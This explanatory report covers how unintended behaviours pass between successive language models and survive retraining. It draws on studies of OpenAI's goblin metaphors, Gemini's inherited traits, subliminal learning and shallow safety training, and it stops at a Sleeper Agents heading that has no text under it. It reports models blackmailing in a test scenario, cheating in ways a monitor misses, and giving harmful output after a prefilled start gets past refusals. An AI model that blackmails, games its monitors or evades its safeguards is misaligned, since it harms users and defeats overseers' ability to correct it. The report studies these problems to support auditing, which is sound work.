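# Auditing whether unintended behaviours persist when AI models are retrained

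## What it means for a behaviour to persist or to be removed

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers don't write a model's behaviours into these numbers by hand, and training often produces behaviours that the developer never aimed for. These unintended behaviours can be harmless, like overusing one metaphor, or dangerous, like cheating on a task and reporting success. Developers retrain and replace their models often, sometimes every few months, and auditing for persistence means checking whether a behaviour seen in the old model also appears in the new one.

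Suppose a company releases a chat assistant that praises weak business plans, which the company did not intend. When a user pastes in a plan for a meal-delivery service that loses money on every order, the assistant calls it bold and well thought out. After complaints, the company retrains the model, and its answers now look measured. Whether the behaviour is gone depends on how the company retrained the model and on what "gone" means.

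### How a release is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose makers published a copy from every stage of training. Its pretraining used 7.1 trillion tokens, followed by about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, and then a stage that taught the model to handle longer documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

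That happens in post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of steps. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to reproduce ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and other qualities. Some developers, including Instella's, add a step between SFT and RL where the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse response.

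The assistant's flattery could come from any of these stages. The people who wrote the example responses may have been kind to founders, or users may have clicked thumbs-up on praise, and a reward signal built on those clicks may have reinforced it. OpenAI added such a signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

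When a developer stops training and releases a model, it releases one snapshot with its weights fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots from various points in training, and evaluations that mostly used the final one. Strictly, a test result applies only to the snapshot that the tester ran.

The developer then starts work on the successor and reuses much of the old material, which may include example responses and reward signals. It may also train the successor on text written by older models. Anthropic's training data, for example, included synthetic data from other models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained specialist models by SFT and RL, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student, a technique called distillation. The student wrote its own responses,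 and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teachers. For tasks without a simple right answer, the model in training also graded its own responses. If a teacher flattered users or a grader rewarded flattery, the student could learn to flatter too.

### What "retraining" can mean

People use the word for at least three operations, and they give the assistant's flattery different chances of survival.

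Continued training trains the released weights further. The company might do this to add a skill, and its customers might do it too if they can download the weights. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that open-weight models are often trained further after release. Whatever in the weights produces the flattery is present from the first step, and it stays unless the new training happens to change it.

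A new post-training run starts again from the base model and repeats SFT and RL, usually with altered data and rewards. OpenAI says each of the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year involved new post-training. Restarting from the base model discards the weight changes that made the assistant flatter people, but the cause of the flattery remains if training still uses the same thumbs-up signal.

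Training from scratch replaces the base model as well. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, for the first time since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026). GPT-5.5 still showed the odd tendency to use goblin metaphors that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces through several earlier models. New weights inherit nothing directly, so any behaviour that persists after training from scratch must have come through data, rewards or the outputs of older models.

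Real releases mix these operations. To make V3.1, DeepSeek trained the original V3 base model on a further 839 billion tokens so that it could handle longer texts, then ran post-training. So an auditor who hears that a developer has "retrained" a model still needs to ask which weights the developer started from and what it reused.

### Putting a number on a behaviour

"The assistant flatters people" is too vague to test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a definition that generalises the measures already in use. Take a distribution of inputs D and, for each input x, decide which outputs count as the behaviour; call that set Y(x). The behaviour rate of a model M is then

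r(M) = Pr[M(x) ∈ Y(x)], with x drawn from D.

The auditor samples rollouts (complete responses), and a person or a judge model decides which ones show the behaviour. The company could write 200 weak plans and ask the assistant about each. If the assistant praises 120 of them, the rate is 60%.

Suppose the assistant flatters mainly when the user says that the plan is their own. That statement is a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the behaviour on. Wang and colleagues check for a trigger by measuring a second rate on matched inputs that lack it. The company tells the assistant that the same 200 plans are a competitor's, and the assistant praises 8 of them, or 4%. If both rates had been 60%, the assistant would be praising plans regardless of whose they were. The measured rate also depends on D, so a company that had tested only competitors' plans would have reported 4%.

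Triggers can be narrow or broad. He et al. trained one model to cheat on multiple-choice questions only when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They trained another on insecure computer code, after which it gave harmful responses to many unrelated prompts, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who felt bored. A tester is unlikely to stumble on a narrow trigger, but once someone knows it, they can write training data that targets it. Broad misbehaviour is easier to notice but harder to target with training data.

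Both models are model organisms, meaning researchers deliberately trained them to have a bad behaviour. They are useful because researchers know which behaviour they planted and can check whether a method finds it. A method that works on a planted behaviour may still fail on one that arose on its own over months of training.

What the auditor can see also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs, and white-box access as access to the weights, the architecture and the activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it works). With black-box access, an auditor can submit business plans and read the replies. Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

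### Suppression and removal

Suppose the company fine-tunes the assistant on a thousand candid reviews of users' own plans to remove the behaviour. He et al. judge any such fix on three questions together: whether the behaviour's rate is low immediately afterwards, whether it stays low under further training, and whether the model's general abilities are intact.

The company retests on 200 new plans, since the model might do well on the old ones only because it has seen them. The model praises four, or 2%, so the fix holds on new inputs. A few months later, the company trains the same weights on bookkeeping problems, with nothing in the data about founders or praise. When it repeats the test, the model praises 70 of the 200 plans, or 35%. The fix had lowered the rate but left the tendency recoverable, which is called suppression. The tendency's return is called reactivation. A behaviour is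 removed if its rate falls and stays down both on new inputs and after further training.

The figures for the assistant are invented, but He and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their experiments. SFT reduced a model's cheating rate to 5.9%, and training on unrelated reasoning problems then raised it to 11.1%.

The question of whether a behaviour returns after further training has to specify which training. Enough examples of flattery would teach any model to flatter, even one that had never flattered anyone, so a return after that kind of training is weak evidence that the old tendency was still there. A return after training on something unrelated, such as bookkeeping problems, is much stronger evidence. A developer's claim that a behaviour has been removed is therefore incomplete unless it states the amount and type of further training it covers.

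The behaviour rate cannot distinguish a real fix from a loss of ability. An assistant that condemns every business plan, or refuses to discuss business at all, has a praise rate of zero. Wang and colleagues describe two model organisms that showed the same planted habit at the same rate, about 71%, but one had deteriorated so far that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Only a separate test of chat quality detected this.

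Some of the literature uses "removal" and "suppression" differently. Work on machine unlearning began with requests to delete personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal as taking the effect of particular training data out of a model, and suppression as keeping certain content out of its outputs. The reference point for removal in this sense is a model retrained from scratch without the data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for reserving the word "unlearning" for methods that make the updated model nearly indistinguishable, under a stated measure of distance, from one trained on everything except a precisely specified "forget set".

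This is a clear standard, but it fits the flattering assistant badly. There may be no forget set to specify, because the habit could come from a great many thumbs-up clicks, few of them related to business. A model retrained without the offending data might also flatter anyway, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and the model might still produce something that resembles him. A developer can therefore remove data without removing a behaviour, or remove a behaviour while the data's influence remains elsewhere in the weights. A standard based on the behaviour rate depends less on where the weights came from and more on what the model does.

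Yoon and colleagues' main warning applies to both standards, though. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten something once it fails to produce the answer on a fixed set of prompts, but a model can pass that test even when what it learned can still be recovered.

### The auditor's two tasks

An auditor may have to find a behaviour that nobody has described yet, or show that a known behaviour is absent. These two tasks require very different evidence.

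Unintended behaviours are hard to find because auditors must decide which behaviour to count before they can measure how often it occurs. When OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, its offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation in its launch process that tracked sycophancy. It began rolling the update back within days.

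In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor finds hidden behaviours. They built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess it. An investigating agent, itself a language model, questioned each one and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which a helper model generated many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. This tool needs only black-box access, and it outperformed all the white-box tools. The agent knew that there was a behaviour to find, which a real auditor does not.

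Still, an auditor can stop searching after finding one prompt on which the assistant reliably praises a hopeless plan. That is enough to show that the behaviour is present, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

Showing that a behaviour is absent has no such end point, because it is a claim about every input the model could receive. A test estimates the behaviour's average over one distribution D, and that average can be close to zero even if the model almost always misbehaves on some rare input. Suppose that after the fix the assistant still flatters users who mention having remortgaged their house, and that one prompt in 10,000 mentions this. A test of 500 prompts drawn from ordinary traffic would have about a 95% chance of containing no such prompt and so missing the behaviour. The company could add prompts about remortgaging, but only if it had already thought of that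 as a possible trigger.

No one can test a model on every possible input. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which allows over 10^500 different prompts of just 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Bogen and colleagues make a related point about outputs, which people may use in a potentially infinite number of contexts. If the company says that the flattery has been removed, and not merely that it is absent today, the claim has to hold for all those inputs, and hold again after each later round of training it is meant to cover.

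## How a behaviour passes from one model to its successor

In April 2026 OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how the goblin habit reached GPT-5.5, even though the company had trained that model from scratch.

### OpenAI's goblins

The habit first drew attention in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming. A word can be rare even after a large percentage rise. For example, a word that went from 4 in every 100,000 responses to 11 would also have risen by 175%.

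GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in mentions of creatures, and this time they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the assistant. Choosing it added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) asking for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

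Mentions of goblins had been increasing from release to release, and the part of the prompt that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures, so the company suspected its training. In RL a model writes many responses to the same task, so OpenAI could use Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure doesn't measure the size of the bias, but RL makes many updates, and a small bonus that usually favours the same kind of response can add up.

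The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins to users without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked how often goblins were mentioned with and without the prompt over the course of training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions doubled under the Nerdy prompt, they roughly doubled elsewhere, from a much lower starting rate. The same weights produce both kinds of response, and nothing in RL limits what the model learns to the prompts where the reward applied.

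What carried the habit into the next model was a loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the high-scoring responses happened to contain creature words. The model then produced more of these words in its rollouts. OpenAI used model-written rollouts as example responses for SFT, and a model trained on those examples was readier still to mention goblins. When the company searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

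OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so the company added an instruction there. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the behaviour without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the behaviour back.

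The account is persuasive, but the evidence for its causal claim is correlational. OpenAI does not report a training run that omitted only the Nerdy reward or only the reused rollouts. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the fix held in later models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed eight developers' releases up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

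### Whether reuse makes a habit grow

OpenAI's loop suggests that a habit should get stronger every time a developer trains on model outputs. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), using seven planted traits, including sycophancy and a superstitious optimism that they called "lucky". In each cycle, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the outputs of the previous cycle's model. A judge model scored the strength of the trait out of 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's in the fourth cycle or later.

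Traits mostly held steady or faded from one model to the next. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chats, traits were amplified in 12 of 270 trials. Amplification was sensitive to small changes in the setup. With 24 examples in the first round, the "lucky" trait grew in some runs, but with 26 it dropped to near zero. Given enough data, a trait could still last for at least 20 cycles.

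Roe and colleagues got reliable growth only when they kept training the same weights from cycle to cycle, using pairs in which the better response came from the latest model and the worse one from the original. When they restarted from the original model each time, the growth nearly always disappeared. If this carries over to commercial training, which is far larger, reused rollouts are enough to sustain a goblin habit, but its increase from release to release probably required continued reinforcement from something like the Nerdy reward.

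Checking rollouts for quality before reuse may not catch a habit. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) studies how to turn a teacher's saved RL rollouts into SFT data for a student, keeping those with correct answers. For coding tasks, the checker extracts the program and runs it, but the student trains on the entire response. On one task, 4 of 16 attempts passed. One of the four was a correct program followed by unrelated code about Android permissions, 6,945 tokens in all, while another solved the task in 114. A response to a maths question about painting a wall reached the right fraction and then discussed spelling. An irrelevant mention of a goblin in the middle of a correct solution would pass the same check.

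### Hereditary traits in Gemini

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied three behaviours in Gemini models and called them hereditary traits. These behaviours are much harder to search for than OpenAI's problem, which the company could search for by keyword.

- **Date confusion.** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and the score is the share of rollouts in which the model expresses doubt.
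- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, the model handles a company's email and comes across an affair that it could use as leverage. The score is the share of rollouts in which it does so.
- **Negative emotion.** The tester tells the model over and over that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

An earlier Google DeepMind experiment had already narrowed down where in training to look. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them SFT but no RL, and compared them with the production models. Their scores on a range of safety tests were very similar, so most of these properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT. The researchers warn against applying this result to other model families or to future Geminis, and the goblin behaviour, which came from RL, supports that warning.

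The team had found that deleting the SFT examples that show a trait often does surprisingly little to stop the data from transmitting it. To find out whether the prompts or the responses were responsible, they kept the prompts fixed and changed the teacher that answered them.

The researchers randomly drew 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show any of the three traits strongly. They used these prompts to make four training sets. One kept the responses Olmo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each answered all the prompts again to produce the other three. The researchers then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set and ran the three tests on the resulting models.

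Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher model. Both appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses and disappeared when Olmo's responses replaced them. The Kimi and GLM sets showed the same pattern, so the result wasn't specific to Olmo's data. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and which model answered Olmo's prompts made little difference.

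### Swapping the teacher and dropping the prompt

Google DeepMind next tested which of the 10,000 responses mattered. It first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random in different proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while relatively few Gemini responses were enough to produce blackmail.

Then the team guessed at subsets. A judge model picked out 734 prompts on which either response mentioned a date, and 540 on which either response involved roleplay. For each subset the researchers ran four trainings:

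1. Gemini answers the subset, and Olmo's responses cover everything else.
2. Olmo's responses cover everything else, and the subset is missing.
3. Olmo's responses cover the subset, and Gemini answers everything else.
4. Gemini answers everything else, and the subset is missing.

In the first run, Gemini's responses to the 734 date prompts were enough to produce date confusion, although more than 92% of the data came from Olmo. In the third run, Olmo's responses to those prompts were enough to prevent it, although Gemini answered all the others. Responses to the roleplay prompts affected blackmail in the same way. But the traits hardly changed in the fourth run, which omitted these prompts.

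The third and fourth runs contain exactly the same Gemini responses, but swapping also gives the student 734 examples of another way to handle dates. Dropping leaves it with no such examples, so it relies on what it can extrapolate from Gemini's other 9,266 responses. A developer's report of deleting every training example related to a behaviour is therefore fairly weak evidence that the next model won't have it.

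The evidence that blackmail comes from roleplay is weaker than the evidence that date confusion comes from date prompts. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional setups, and that a student model that learns to play along also learns to blackmail. However, almost every subset they tried affected blackmail. One contained just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, which either model had refused to answer. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts raised the blackmail rate, even though they made up less than 1% of the mix. For date confusion, by contrast, only the date prompts had more effect than their number would predict.

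### What could explain the inheritance

Google DeepMind considered seven possible explanations for why filtering fails. The results are evidence against most of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | How the trait would arise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data at all would bring it out | Ruled out: other teachers' responses did not |
| Gaps in the prompts | SFT never covers the test situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Ruled out: with the same prompts, the teacher made the difference |
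| Bad prompts | Some prompts teach the trait whoever answers them | Ruled out for the same reason |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the student that it is Gemini, and it fills in the rest from what it has read about Gemini | Weakened: a single "Gemini-ness" should move all three traits together |
| Subliminal learning | The responses contain statistical traces of the teacher that have nothing to do with their meaning | Weakened: student and teacher started from different weights |
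| Persona from SFT | The student infers what sort of assistant would write these responses, and the trait fits that assistant | Open |
| Mild examples | Faint versions of the trait get past the filter and generalise to stronger ones | Open |

The smooth rise in date confusion mildly supports the idea that the model infers a persona from SFT, since each additional Gemini response would give it slightly more evidence about the assistant. However, the rise would look much the same if it came from the combined effect of many examples that each showed the confusion faintly, and the researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

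Negative emotion needs a separate explanation. Olmo's prompts and Gemini's may differ in how well they cover frustrating conversations, or Gemini's prompts may provoke frustrated responses that the student then learns. The team did not determine which. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Gemini's base model scored clearly higher than Olmo's after training on identical data.

A smaller follow-up with open models reproduced the main result in one model but not in another. Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of a similar test, answered 20,000 Olmo-style prompts. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on those answers raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay left the rate at 26%. Having Qwen3.5-9B answer those 844 prompts instead lowered it to 8.7%, still well above Qwen's own 2%. Training a Qwen base model on the same Gemma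 answers produced almost no blackmail, so a model doesn't always inherit the behaviour.

In this follow-up, unlike in Gemini, the teacher did pass on negative emotion. A Qwen base model picked it up from Gemma 3 27B even after a judge had removed every response with a visible trace of it. A stricter filter that removed about twice as many responses only lowered the student's score from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. Removing every response that mentioned Gemma or Google didn't help either, which is further evidence against the idea that the student acts out what it has read about a particular model.

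The oddest case involved Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects that are sensitive in China. After training on its answers to the 20,000 general prompts, a Llama model denied about 35% of such facts, up from about 1%, even though the filter had found only four responses on those subjects and removed them. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to around 5%.

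### Subliminal learning

Filters could also fail because the trait isn't in the meaning of the text at all. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy then tended to choose owls when asked about its favourite animal.

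The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed from teacher to student through code.

Worse traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or hostile answers, write out its reasoning on maths problems. They kept only correct solutions with unobjectionable reasoning, but the student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. The researchers looked for the signal in the data with language-model classifiers and by reading many examples themselves, but couldn't find it.

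### Why a single step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. The core argument takes only a few lines if we measure the gap between student and teacher by squared error.

Let student and teacher start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher acquires its trait through one small training step, which moves it to θ₀ + εd. Here d is the direction in which the teacher's own loss falls fastest, the loss being whatever measure of error gave it the trait, and ε is a small positive number. Now give both models some input x, which can be anything. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on x with respect to its weights, the two outputs differ by approximately

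f_teacher(x) − f_student(x) ≈ εJd.

The student takes one gradient step to reduce half the square of this difference. With a step size of η, its weights change by

Δθ = ηJᵀ(f_teacher(x) − f_student(x)) ≈ ηεJᵀJd.

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product with d:

d · Δθ ≈ ηε‖Jd‖².

The right-hand side is a squared length times two positive numbers, so it can't be negative. The input x enters only through J, so the choice of training data affects how far the student moves in the teacher's direction but can't make it move in the opposite direction. Because the teacher's loss falls along d, that loss also falls or stays the same for the student, even if x is a list of numbers and the loss concerns owls.

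The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's in many ways unrelated to owls, so there is no reason to expect its step to align with d. The theorem also covers only one very small step, whereas real training takes thousands and usually uses sampled text instead of the teacher's full output. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect subliminal learning but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

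In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained on numbers its predecessor generated. The original teachers named the owl in every response, the first students in 55.6% of responses, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The unmodified model never named it in 300 tries. The researchers chose two of their three chains because more of the teacher's output passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

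The tenth-generation models also had an unplanned trigger, Qwen's default system prompt, which Vo and colleagues had used when training every generation. When they removed the prompt, the students didn't mention owls in any of 180 responses. The students' internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as that of the teachers that favoured owls. Adding a student's own shift to the untouched model made that model name owls, even without the system prompt.

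### How much the shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. The only clear transfer between different models was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably came from the same checkpoint. Other experiments had largely similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Olmo and Qwen in either direction, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer between models is substantially weaker than transfer within one.

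This would make subliminal learning mainly a problem for successors that reuse the old base model, and not for those trained from scratch.

The condition that teacher and student share a starting model is looser than it first seemed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran number-sequence experiments on small models and counted how often a student's preference was stronger than every control student's. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, still more than chance would produce, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also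 made the student worse at ordinary language.

The gap between matching and different models narrowed when the student trained on text it wrote itself, the kind of distillation DeepSeek used for V4. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This was partly because the teacher gave animal words a slightly higher probability even though the text contained no bears, and the student could learn from that. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and left out 43 animal names, transfer fell sharply, though not to zero when teacher and student shared a base.

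Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. Tang and colleagues observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be strictly necessary.

### Why Gemini's traits don't fit

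Google DeepMind gives two reasons to doubt that the hereditary traits it describes are passed on subliminally. The student, Gemini 3 Flash, and the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, have different initial weights. The students also scored differently from their teachers, showing less date confusion and more blackmail.

Tang and colleagues' results weaken the first reason, since different starting weights no longer rule out subliminal transfer. But the transfer they found through sampled numbers was mostly faint. The swapping experiments are probably better evidence. A signal unrelated to meaning should be present in all of Gemini's responses, so replacing the 7% that mention dates should have left most of the signal in place, but it removed the trait. This suggests that the trait passes through something in what those responses say about dates and how they say it.

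A model can pick up a disposition from an unrelated model by training on ordinary text that the other model wrote. *Imprinting* (2026) describes distillation on ordinary tasks from teachers that differed in how willing they were to accept harm for a practical goal. Across six teacher–student pairs, the students picked up some of the teacher's attitude along with its skills. The effect was most consistent with teachers from the Qwen3-32B family, and weaker and less consistent with Mistral teachers.

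Auditors need different precautions for the two mechanisms. Using a student with a different base model should greatly weaken a subliminal signal in sampled text, but it did nothing to stop Gemini's date confusion. Using a different teacher on the relevant prompts worked for date confusion, but this requires knowing which prompts are relevant.

### When only scores pass between models

A developer who never trains a model on another model's text may still pass on that other model's behaviour. In one experiment in *Imprinting*, teachers only scored responses that the students had written themselves, and the students still picked up the teachers' attitude to harm.

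In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) narrowed the channel further, to a single score per attempt. Their student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, eight attempts at a time. They prompted or fine-tuned a judge model to love a particular animal, then used its score for each attempt as the reward in RL. The animal's name never appeared. To isolate the effect of the preference, they paired each run with an otherwise identical one in which the judge loved a different animal.

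Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, and in 17 of them the student's preferences shifted detectably towards the judge's. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the shift disappeared. The shift was small. In the example they give for scale, the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed by about 7% between the paired runs, far too little to notice in conversation.

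Kim and Choi's results with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers are more worrying, because the student's answers shifted toward the judge's preference in some settings. Most of their judges were copies of the student's own starting model, the same arrangement DeepSeek used when it had V4 grade its own responses. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

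## What further training does to a behaviour already present

A developer that discovers an unwanted behaviour usually keeps training the same weights, either on examples of better responses or with a penalty for bad ones. That training, or later training for an unrelated purpose, may remove the behaviour, leave it unchanged, or only stop it from appearing in tests.

### Training corrects the inputs it visits

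Suppose the company with the flattering assistant fine-tunes it on candid reviews of business plans. Each step of SFT takes a prompt x with a wanted response y and moves the weights θ in the direction that makes y more likely:

Δθ = η∇log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in reply to x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. The same step also changes the probability of every other response y′ to every other prompt x′, by approximately

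Δlog π(y′ | x′) ≈ η∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x).

The step makes y′ more likely if this dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the dot product is close to zero, the step barely affects y′. Candour about a meal-delivery plan will probably carry over to a plan for a bakery, because the model handles the two prompts similarly. The training data contains no poems, so whether candour also carries over to a user's poems has to be tested.

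*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of retraining that only partly removed a behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. They were about ten times as common when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the original coding tasks. The rate was still only 0.41%, and most of these answers came from two of the eight questions, but the original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

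RL with a penalty has a similar limit, because the penalty applies only to what the developer's monitor detects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies tasks where models can get reward by cheating as well as by honest work, and a monitor detects only some ways of cheating. Penalising the detected cheats led models to cheat at a high rate in ways the monitor missed. A developer who measured the result with the same monitor would conclude that the penalty had worked.

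### Safety training and the first few tokens

A fix can also cover the right prompts but affect only the beginning of each response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models, which had no safety training. They fed each pair the same harmful answers and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

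The first few tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Llama-2's chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

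To see why this is enough, split a harmful response h into its first token h₁ and everything after it:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁).

If training drives the first factor to zero, the whole response has zero probability, even if the second factor is still one.

Ordinary training does little to change what a model writes after the opening of a harmful answer. In SFT, the model imitates human experts, who don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In RL, the model is scored on its own responses. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it rarely writes the later part of a harmful answer, so that part is rarely penalised.

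Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2's chat model to begin its responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases with five such tokens and in 57.0% with 40. The researchers then trained it on 256 examples that opened with harmful text and switched to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. After this training, the rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%.

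Further training on harmless data can also weaken shallow safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2's chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning it on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and on maths problems to 3.3%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the summarisation training with a constraint that kept the first five tokens' probabilities close to their original values, the rate rose only to 3.2%. Gemma's rate hardly changed under any of the three kinds of training, with or without the constraint, so the same harmless data can affect two models very differently.

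These are old models, and the evidence about newer ones is thinner. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this. Its own method trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond, and the training affects the whole assessment. The finding of shallowness also concerns refusals, which tend to have stock openings. A habit like the goblin metaphors can appear anywhere in a response, so a developer could not suppress it just by changing the opening.

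### Sleeper Agents and its replication

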